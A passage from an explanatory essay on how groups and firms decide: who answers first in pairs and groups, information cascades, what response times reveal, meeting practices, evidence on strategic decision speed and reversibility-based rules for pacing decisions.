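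In pairs, the member with the lower threshold tended to answer first, and did so more often when the gap between the two thresholds was wider. Skill had no detectable effect on who went first. When the hasty member's threshold was lower, the first answers were less accurate, and so was the pair overall. The careful member's threshold had no detectable effect on accuracy, so pairing a careful person with a hasty one may not make the pair more accurate. This difference between the two members is uncertain because there were only 42 pairs, and the plausible range for the hasty member's effect starts just above zero and overlaps the range for the careful member's.

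To measure how much people followed each other, the researchers added a social drift rate to the diffusion model. Once a partner's choice appears, it pushes the other person's balance of evidence towards that choice at a steady rate. This rate averaged 0.58 for the hasty members and 0.40 for the careful ones. Fitting the simple formulas to the solo averages gives a drift rate of about 0.25 and a threshold of about 2.9, so a partner's answer seems to have influenced people more strongly than the dots did. If a follower has those solo values and a social drift rate of 0.40, and her own evidence is evenly balanced when her partner answers, she will be right 87% of the time if the partner was right and 39% if the partner was wrong.

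Even so, people were as accurate in pairs as they had been alone, because the two members adjusted to each other. Hasty members raised their thresholds. Careful members lowered theirs somewhat, but also gave less weight to their partner's answers the hastier that partner was. In simulations by Kuroda and colleagues, these adjustments were roughly the right ones. Hasty members gained from following their partners, whose choices were usually better than their own, while careful members did best with a social drift rate of about 0.3 and lost accuracy when it was much higher. The best use of a partner's answers beat ignoring them by only about 1.5 percentage points, perhaps because both people were looking at the same dots, so a misleading run of pictures could lead both to the wrong answer.

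A committee would probably adjust less well than these pairs, which learned after each of 76 trials who had been right. A firm may not learn for a year, if ever, whether it chose the right supplier. The researchers expect hasty partners to do more harm when people get no such feedback.

### Dominant people and the first answer

Nobody in that experiment could speak, so a forceful manner couldn't help anyone. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff published a study in 2009 of groups that met face to face. According to dvm360's *Speak up-or forever fall behind*, they put 68 students who didn't know each other into 17 same-gender groups and gave each 45 minutes to design an environmental organisation or a website, with a $400 prize for the winners. Independent observers judged videotapes of the groups. People who behaved dominantly came across as more competent, whether or not they were.

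The second study used maths problems so that the researchers could check who was good at the task. Students filled in a questionnaire about how dominant they were, then solved the problems in groups. The more dominant students tended to become leaders, although they were no better at maths. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anybody had suggested. Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* reports that students thought the most talkative members were the smartest, even when they had offered more wrong answers than quieter ones. It also reports that the leaders scored no higher than anyone else on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Anderson said dominant people took charge because "they jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said".

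The 94% doesn't prove that groups followed blindly. On an easy problem the first answer is usually right, and the others may have checked it and agreed. It would be more useful to know how often groups kept a wrong first answer. But the finding about ability doesn't depend on this, since going first gave people more influence than their maths ability justified.

People who speak first often speak most. The babble hypothesis holds that the amount people say, not its quality, determines who emerges as the leader of a group. MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) found in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* that speaking time still predicted who emerged as leader after they accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. In a later summary, *Speaking Time and Leadership*, MacLaren (2021) describes this link as far stronger than the one between leadership and tests of ability or personality.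 Quantity clearly matters, but showing that quality doesn't would require a good measure of quality. In PsyPost's *People who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), the team allows that it may not have found the best way to quantify what people said.

People who already lead may simply talk more, so researchers ran a newer experiment to test which causes which. In LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), 198 students in 38 teams worked through a simulated climb of Everest over Zoom. Each member had facts that nobody else had, such as the weather forecast or a climber's health, and the researchers assigned the roles at random. Those who spoke for a larger share of the time got higher ratings as leaders. Random roles help separate the effect of talking from that of personality, but a role could also raise a person's ratings directly. MacLaren's team found that men got higher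 leadership ratings even after accounting for how much they spoke, while the Everest study found no significant gender difference, though 38 teams could easily be too few to detect a modest one.

A leadership title also makes people talk more. The Center for Creative Leadership's *Speaking Time and Leadership* (2025) reports that merely calling someone the leader raised their speaking time by 150% to 300%. The person with the title is therefore likely to do most of the talking, and the others are likely to see that as leadership.

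### How sensible people can all agree on the wrong answer

A group can follow its first speakers even if nobody is dominant or timid. The review article *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of shoppers who join a long queue at a market stall because they assume the people in it know something. In the extreme case, an information cascade, the earlier choices are so one-sided that it is optimal for each new person to copy them and ignore their own knowledge, according to *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*.

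Suppose several people must say in turn whether to renew or drop a supplier. Each has one private clue, which points to the right answer two times in three. The first person follows their clue. So does the second, if we assume that people go with their own clue when the evidence is even. Now suppose the first two both say "drop" but the third person's clue favours renewing. The third person can work out that two clues favour dropping and one favours renewing, so dropping is right with a probability of 67%. They say "drop", and so does everyone after them, whatever their own clues. Eight people may end up agreeing on the basis of only two clues. The chance that the first two clues are both wrong, which leads the group to the wrong answer, is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

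The table gives the chance that the majority is right under three ways of deciding.

| People | All vote in private | All speak in turn | All copy the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| 5 | 79% | 77% | 67% |
| 9 | 86% | 79% | 67% |
| 15 | 91% | 80% | 67% |

Speaking in turn makes a small group's decisions almost no worse if people reason like this. The harm grows with group size because the later speakers add nothing. Copying the first speaker is much worse at any size, and the maths groups came close to doing that.

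People rely on their own information more than the theory assumes. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested cascades in 1997 by having people guess in turn which of two urns the experimenter had picked, after each had privately seen one ball from it. Frydman and Krajbich (2022), in *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information*, adapted this game for 72 students in groups of eight, with clues that were right two times in three and a dollar for each correct guess. When earlier choices outnumbered a student's own clue by two, the student still followed the clue 51% of the time. Doing so slightly lowers the student's earnings on average, but it helps later students by giving them new information.

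### What hesitation gives away

In a cascade, people's choices stop revealing what they know, but their response times may still reveal it. Among students who went along with the majority, those whose own clue agreed with it took 1.9 seconds on average, and those whose clue disagreed took 3.9 seconds.

The next person can use the speed of an answer. In the supplier example, suppose the first three people have all said "drop" and you are fourth, with a clue that favors renewing. If you learn nothing from the third person's answer, dropping has a 67% probability of being right. If that answer came at once, the third person's clue probably favored dropping too, which makes three clues against yours and raises the probability to 80%. If it came slowly, their clue probably matched yours, so the clues are split two against two and either choice is equally likely to be right.

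In half of the rounds, Frydman and Krajbich showed students how long earlier students had taken to choose. In those rounds, students whose clue conflicted with the previous choice followed their clue 65.5% of the time if that choice had been slow and 33.1% if it had been quick. Without the times, the figures were 42.7% and 38.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the times barely changed the average payoff, because most groups were already moving toward the right choice. But in rounds where the first two clues had both been wrong, later students with a conflicting clue earned an average of 30 cents with the times and 11 cents without them.

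A quick answer was therefore a sign of a clear clue in this experiment, but of a hasty person in the one with the dots. This is probably because the students with the urn problem had all their evidence from the start. Waiting gave them nothing new, so a delay was a sign of conflict, and slower students were no more accurate than quicker ones. In the other experiment, new dots kept appearing, so people who waited had seen more. In Medical Xpress' *When to break from the herd* (2021), Krajbich says that researchers still have to work out when a fast decision signals confidence and when it signals thoughtlessness. As a first guess, a chair could check whether people have finished reading, then question hesitation if they have and quick answers if they haven't.

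People can also fake their timing. Players in the urn game had nothing to gain by hiding their doubts, but many people at work do. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) found that buyers in bargaining experiments rejected an offer more slowly when they were giving up a larger gain. A buyer who knows this has a reason to control how long they take to answer.

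### What a chair can do

Chairs have several ways to keep members from adopting the first answer instead of thinking for themselves. The evidence for these methods is mostly indirect, because the experiments took place in laboratories and online, and none compared ways of running a committee.

The first step is to have everyone write down an answer before anybody speaks. Each note should give the answer, the main reason, how sure the person is, and any fact the others may not have, since the Everest teams could succeed only if members shared what they alone knew. The cascade table shows the possible gain from writing answers down first. Kuroda and colleagues also note that in most research on group decisions, which typically predicts that sharing information helps, people decide alone before they exchange views.

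If five people spend 15 minutes writing notes, at the $20 an hour assumed earlier, the notes cost $25. If the notes raise the chance of the right choice from 67% to 79%, they are worth the money whenever the right choice is worth at least about $200 more than the wrong one. People may also feel that they have to defend what they wrote. The chair can reduce this by collecting the notes and reading out all the reasons before saying who wrote what.

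When there is no time for notes, a fixed delay is a quicker substitute. The chair asks the question, and nobody answers for, say, two minutes. Quick people then lose the advantage of speaking while the others are still reading, but the delay won't make them more careful. Frydman and Krajbich gave every student ten seconds to choose and revealed each choice only at the end. Choosing quickly saved no time, but the students still typically decided within two to four seconds.

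The delay also hides who hesitated, because everyone who agrees after two minutes of silence looks equally sure. The same was true in the rounds without response times, where groups that had started wrong did worst. So the chair should ask people directly how sure they are, for example out of ten. People can fake a number more easily than a pause, so this only partly replaces seeing them hesitate.

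If the most junior person speaks first and the most senior last, nobody can simply agree with the boss. Part of the case for this order is that leaders who talk too much can hurt their teams' performance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* describes an experiment in which some people, before a group task, wrote about a time they had felt powerful. Those who also had formal authority dominated the discussion, and their teams did worse. Without formal leaders, the writing exercise made no difference. Reminding leaders that everyone had something unique to contribute helped, and a chair can give that reminder in one sentence.

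Speaking order also affects how much evidence agreement provides. In *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, people used speaking order and social status to judge whether a series of matching opinions was a cascade. Three juniors who favour renewal give the director some evidence if they speak before her, but very little if they speak after.

If junior members speak first, they can start a cascade themselves, and they may know the least. The first speaker also risks being wrong in front of everyone. Both problems shrink if people write down their views beforehand and read them out. Speaking order makes no difference if everyone knows the director's view before the meeting, as they often do.

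Last, the chair can ask for a second private answer once everyone has heard the reasons. Hasty people should gain most from this. In the simulations of the dots task, they were the ones who improved by following their partners, but they had usually chosen before seeing a partner's answer. *Integration of individual and social information for decision-making in groups* used a similar sequence to study how people revise their views. Participants judged a punishment and rated their confidence, saw what they believed was the average judgment of 4 or 19 other people, and then reconsidered. Because a computer had made up the averages, the study could measure how far people moved but not whether they moved in the right direction.

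A second round takes more time, and its answers are no longer independent. If four of five people favoured other plans in the first round and all five favour Mara's in the second, they may have heard a good argument or just a confident one. It is safer to keep both sets of answers, decide on the second, and ask anyone who switched what changed their mind. Someone who can name a fact probably learned something. Asking matters most with careful people, because they lose accuracy when they rely too much on hasty colleagues.

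### When to let someone lead

Sometimes the person who answers first knows the most. Kurvers, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *Self-organized flexible leadership promotes collective intelligence in human groups*, gave groups a simulated task of spotting predators and tracked what each member knew beforehand. During the group decision, people timed their answers according to how accurate their own information was. If the best-informed people speak first and the others follow, the group does better than if everyone spoke in random order. Kuroda and colleagues suggest that their result differed because their groups were much smaller or because speed in their task had little to do with skill.

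A group with one real expert may do worse by counting private votes than by following the expert. Suppose Mara is right about suppliers 80% of the time and her four colleagues are each right 60% of the time, all independently. If each of the five has one vote, the majority is right 75% of the time, so the manager would do better to ask only Mara. If he weighted the votes perfectly, he would overrule her only when all four colleagues disagreed with her, and he would be right 80.5% of the time. That is half a percentage point better than Mara alone, which seldom justifies a meeting. He can rely on Mara only if he knows from her record that she is the expert, because manner and speaking early misled the students in the maths groups.

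Letting the first speaker decide also makes sense when delay does more damage than a mistake, as in a fire, or when the group can easily reverse the decision. If nobody cares much which of two meeting rooms the firm books, the first suggestion is fine.

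## Setting the pace of decisions in an organisation

A firm can take a year to decide a question that its managers discuss for only a few days, because they spend the rest of the year waiting for a report, a meeting or somebody's agreement. Research on decision speed in firms therefore measures something different from the seconds Mara took to recommend a one-year renewal. It mostly concerns strategic decisions, which are rare, high-stakes choices such as whether to launch a product or form an alliance with another company.

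### Eight computer makers

The best-known study, *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989), examined eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees in 1984 and 1985, when IBM had entered the market and demand was growing quickly. Eisenhardt and her team asked every top executive at these firms what happened and when. They timed one or two major decisions at each firm from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act. The firms' names are pseudonyms.

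| | Months to decide | Options considered | Operations meetings a week | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | 3 | 4 | 3 | Sales up 50%, sold shares to the public |
| Forefront | 2 | 3 | 2 | Sales tripled, sold shares to the public |
| Promise | 4 | 3 | 2 | Sales up 500%, smaller losses |
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 and 2 | 3 | Sales up 50%, broke even |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 2 | New chief executive, then sales up 50% |
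| Neutron | 12 | 2 | 1 | Bankrupt |
| Alpha | 12 | 2 | 1 | Sales down 1%, small profit |
| Presidential | 18 | 2 | 0 | Sales down 30%, further losses |

Eisenhardt found that the four fast teams often used more information than the slow ones and usually compared more options. Many earlier researchers had assumed that firms decide quickly by using less information and considering fewer options. The fast teams' information was about the present. Executives at Zap, a fast firm, checked orders every day and engineering schedules every week, while those at Omicron, a slow one, spent about six months forecasting technical trends. So Zap's managers had done much of their thinking before a big question came up.

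Considering several options at once also saved time. When Zap needed cash, it negotiated with several possible partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and a share sale. When its preferred partner dropped out, it quickly made a deal with the next one. Presidential worked on a single product idea for nine months, and when that fell through, it needed another five months to find a replacement.

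Giving one person all the power did not reliably speed up decisions. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year, until his team rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting. He then hastily chose a different product that nobody had seriously analysed. At the four fast firms, everyone had a say and the team tried to agree. If it couldn't, the chief executive decided, often together with the manager whose area it was. Each of these chief executives also relied on an experienced adviser. Triumph's found nobody suitable in the firm, so he hired a consultant he had known for about 15 years.

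Eisenhardt concluded that faster firms did better, but she called the evidence "tenuous" because so much else affects a firm's results. She also formed her conclusions from eight firms and did not test them on others. The study describes well how some firms decided quickly, but it is weak evidence that speed made them succeed.

### Whether the result holds elsewhere

Judge and Miller (1991) found that firms making faster decisions considered more options at once in every setting they studied, but that speed was associated with better performance only in fast-changing markets. *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) used data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that faster decisions predicted later growth and profit.

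In *Deciding Fast*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) studied the quality of individual decisions rather than firms' overall results. They surveyed two senior managers at each of 117 British firms about one recent decision, most often an investment in marketing. One manager rated how quickly the team had decided and what the market was like, and the other rated how well the decision had turned out. On its own, speed had a small effect on decision quality that could easily have been due to chance (a coefficient of 0.10). How thoroughly the team had gathered and analysed information was a much better predictor (0.36). Quick teams were, on average, no less thorough than slow ones (the correlation between speed and thoroughness was 0.01).

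The effect of speed depended on how fast the market changed and whether it offered plenty of opportunities or was so harsh that one mistake could ruin a firm. The table shows whether faster decisions turned out better or worse. The *t* value is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty, and a value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Plenty of opportunities | Harsh market |
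|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing market | Better (*t* = 4.0) | Worse (*t* = −2.2) |
| Slow-changing market | Perhaps slightly worse (*t* = −1.8) | No clear effect (*t* = 0.9) |

Shepherd and colleagues explain this by arguing that a firm in a rich market can afford to correct a bad decision, and its rivals are busy with opportunities of their own. In a harsh market, the firm may not have the money to try again, and rivals soon copy whatever worked, so the advantage of moving first doesn't last. The explanation is plausible, but the study covered only 117 firms across four kinds of market, and none were very small or very large.

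Studies of other kinds of speed also give mixed results. *Organizational speed as a dynamic capability* (Dykes, Hughes-Morgan and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which responding quickly to rivals improved performance, and one in which the speed of combining two merged companies made no significant difference. It also divides a firm's speed into how quickly it notices a problem, decides what to do and carries out the decision. If Mara's firm took five months to notice that deliveries were late and will take four to switch suppliers, cutting the decision from two weeks to two days would hardly matter.

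### Other explanations for the link

A successful firm may find it easier to decide quickly, because it has spare cash and its managers have less to fight over. Sales at all four of Eisenhardt's fast firms were already rising in 1983 and 1984, while sales at the slow ones were flat or falling. The fast firms' speed may have caused their growth or resulted from it. Baum and Wally's finding about later performance makes the latter less likely, but something lasting, such as a capable management team, could still produce both quick decisions and years of profit.

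Surveys also leave out firms that have failed, as the early studies of market pioneers did. Suppose 100 firms decide quickly and 100 slowly. Forty of the quick ones go bankrupt and the other 60 grow by 20%, while ten of the slow ones go bankrupt and the other 90 grow by 10%. A survey of the survivors would show the quick firms growing twice as fast, but an equal investment in each of the 100 quick firms would have lost 28%, against 1% for the slow ones. There is some evidence that quick firms do fail more often. Shepherd and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Forbes in which new firms that made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive. Eisenhardt's study has less of this problem because she followed her firms afterwards, and the one that went bankrupt was slow.

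Managers' memories are another weakness. Managers who know how a decision turned out may remember it as decisive if it worked and as rushed or late if it failed. Eisenhardt reduced this problem by building each timeline from several executives' accounts. Shepherd and colleagues reduced it by asking one manager about speed and another about quality, but both had helped to make the decision, so the manager rating its quality was judging their own decision.

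Together, the studies support deciding quickly in a fast-changing market where the firm can recover from mistakes. They don't show that a typical firm would do better by speeding up. The practices of Eisenhardt's fast teams seem safer to copy than their deadlines, because tracking current figures and comparing several options should help even if decisions take just as long.

### How one hurried decision creates the next

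For *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) spent 19 months observing an internet start-up. They concluded that a firm's need for fast action can come from its own past emphasis on speed as well as from the market, which managers usually see as the cause. According to Shepherd and colleagues, the start-up made decisions faster and faster until it went bankrupt.

Suppose a team faces five new decisions a week. Careful decisions take four hours each, and 10% go wrong and come back the next week as more urgent decisions. Hurried decisions take two hours each, but 60% come back.

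| | Careful: decisions | Careful: hours | Hurried: decisions | Hurried: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Week 2 | 5.5 | 22 | 8 | 16 |
| Week 3 | 5.6 | 22 | 9.8 | 20 |
| Week 5 | 5.6 | 22 | 11.5 | 23 |
| Eventually | 5.6 | 22 | 12.5 | 25 |

Hurrying halves the work in the first week, so it looks like a success. By the fifth week it takes more time than being careful, and the team has twice as many decisions to make. Managers who respond by hurrying even more make the problem worse. They may also blame the market, since each urgent decision seems to come from outside the firm. If only a third of the hurried decisions had to be made again, the team would spend 15 hours a week on decisions and hurrying would save time. The result depends on how many decisions are repeated, which few firms count.

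One start-up can show that the trap exists but not how common it is, and many internet companies failed in those years whatever their pace. Porchlight Books' *The Wisdom of Slowing Down* describes technical debt, the work that engineers put off when they rush out code with bugs or poor documentation, and organisational debt, the equivalent for a firm's structure and culture. In STVP's *Speed versus long term success* (2024), a Stanford interview, the management researcher Huggy Rao says that an emphasis on speed leads to errors and lies. One way out of the trap is to stop taking on new work, as the navigation company Waze did when it halted product development for six weeks.

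### Reversible decisions and the 70% rule

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave managers a simple way to decide how much care a decision needs. The Los Angeles Times article *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016) quotes his definition of Type 1 decisions as "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible". He called these one-way doors and wanted managers to make them slowly. Type 2 decisions are two-way doors, because a firm can go back if it doesn't like the result. According to Business Insider, Bezos warned that large organisations tend to use the slow process for both types, which makes them sluggish and afraid to experiment. Amazon's Marketplace, where other firms sell their goods, came after two failed attempts, Auctions and zShops. In its letter for 2024, Amazon repeats the distinction and says that people can make two-way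 decisions "quickly and locally".

The advice Howard quotes, to wait for about 70% of the information, comes from Amazon's letter for 2016, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*. It is a rule of thumb, not a research finding, and Bezos qualified it with "probably" and "somewhere around". Nobody can measure the percentage either. A manager who knows nine of the ten things he wanted to know about a supplier has 90% of the information by count, but the missing item may be whether the supplier is about to go bankrupt.

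The reversibility rule is easier to apply, but few decisions are completely reversible or irreversible, so it helps to estimate the cost of reversing them. Suppose Mara's firm is choosing between two new suppliers, and each month with the old one costs it an extra $12,000. If it chooses today, it has a 30% chance of picking the wrong one. A month of checking would cut that to 10%. If reversing a wrong choice costs *R*, deciding today costs 0.3 × *R* on average, and waiting a month costs $12,000 + 0.1 × *R*.

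| | Cost of reversing | Average cost of deciding today | Average cost of waiting a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly contract | $10,000 | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| One year, with a break clause | $40,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| Five years, with no way out | $200,000 | $60,000 | $32,000 |

The firm should wait only if reversing the decision would cost more than $60,000, the cost of five months of delay. Even for the five-year contract, a second month of checking isn't worth it if it only cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 5%, because it would save $10,000 on average and cost $12,000. A break clause that lowered the cost of reversing that contract to $40,000 would be worth up to $20,000, because the firm could decide today at an average cost of $12,000 instead of waiting a month at an average cost of $32,000.

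The cost of reversing a decision also includes the losses before anyone notices the mistake. Suppose the wrong supplier costs the firm $8,000 a month in spoiled parts. If the firm takes six months to notice, the cost of reversing the one-year contract rises from $40,000 to $88,000, and it should wait after all. If it checks the parts after one month, the cost is $48,000 and it can decide today. A firm that checks its results promptly can therefore decide more quickly.

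Some decisions are formally reversible but hard to reverse in practice. A firm can rehire the staff it dismissed, but the best ones may have found other jobs. A manager who publicly backed a supplier may refuse to admit the mistake, and so never use the break clause in the contract. Eisenhardt suggests that people who consider several options at once become less attached to any one of them.

### When quick decisions earn promotion

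Colleagues notice a delay at once, but it may take them a year to notice a bad decision. The Harvard Gazette's *From decisive to dithering* (2014) describes people in a queue getting irritated with a customer who can't choose an ice-cream flavour. A manager who takes three weeks over a contract can expect similar irritation from colleagues, who never see the mistakes that the extra weeks prevented. If the firm promotes people who look decisive, managers will learn to answer quickly even when the decision is hard to reverse.

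Wally and Baum (1994), in *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making*, used data from 151 firms and found that chief executives decided faster if they had higher cognitive ability, but also if they relied more on intuition, tolerated more risk or were keener to act. A firm that selects for speed may therefore promote both very able people and gamblers, and a few successes won't show which are which. If ten managers each make three bold decisions with a 50% chance of success, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them will be right all three times.

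*Organizations that move fast really do break things*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that organisations whose culture favours quick progress over assessment are more likely to make unethical decisions. It is uncertain whether the culture causes the misconduct, since careless leaders could create both.

A firm has to record how decisions turn out, as well as how long they take, to find out whether its quick managers are good. Suppose Elena and Victor each made 40 decisions last year, and each day of delay cost $500 per decision. Reversing a decision would have cost $1,000 for 30 of each manager's decisions and $100,000 for the other ten.

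| | Elena | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, cheap to reverse | 1 day | 6 days |
| Reversed, of 30 | 9 | 3 |
| Cost of delays and reversals | $24,000 | $93,000 |
| Average time, expensive to reverse | 3 days | 20 days |
| Reversed, of 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of delays and reversals | $415,000 | $200,000 |

A firm that looks only at times will promote Elena, and one that counts only reversals will promote Victor, who had 4 to Elena's 13. Neither measure shows that Elena did better on the cheap decisions and Victor on the expensive ones. Splitting the work that way would have cost $224,000 for 40 decisions, less than either of them cost alone. But the difference on the expensive decisions may be luck. If the two were equally good and five of the 20 expensive decisions were bound to fail, Elena would still get at least four of those five about 15% of the time, so the firm needs several years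 of records before it judges either of them.

Counting reversals can also backfire. If a reversal damages a manager's career, managers will stick with bad decisions to avoid recording one. The firm should therefore check the results of decisions that nobody reversed, and credit people who notice their own mistakes early.

### Sorting decisions by pace

1. List the decisions waiting for an answer, with the date each question first came up and the name of the person who will decide. If a decision is waiting for a meeting and not for information, hold the meeting or let that person decide.
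2. Estimate what a month's delay costs and what it would cost to reverse a wrong choice, including the losses before anyone would notice. Rough figures are enough for most decisions.
3. Multiply the cost of reversing by how much a month of checking would lower the chance of a mistake. If the result is less than the cost of the delay, decide now.
4. If reversing would be too expensive, try to make it cheaper before you slow down. Ask for a trial order, a shorter contract or a break clause, or start in one department.
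5. For the decisions that deserve more time, name the missing facts that could change the answer, compare at least two options side by side, and set a date. Agree in advance who will choose if the group can't.
6. When you decide, write down what you expect to happen and when you will check. For a new supplier, that might be the share of faulty parts after the first month.
7. Be more cautious than the figures suggest if money is short and the market is harsh, since the firm may not get another chance.
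8. Every three months, count how many urgent decisions came from earlier decisions that went wrong. If the share is rising, stop new projects for a few weeks and fix the causes.
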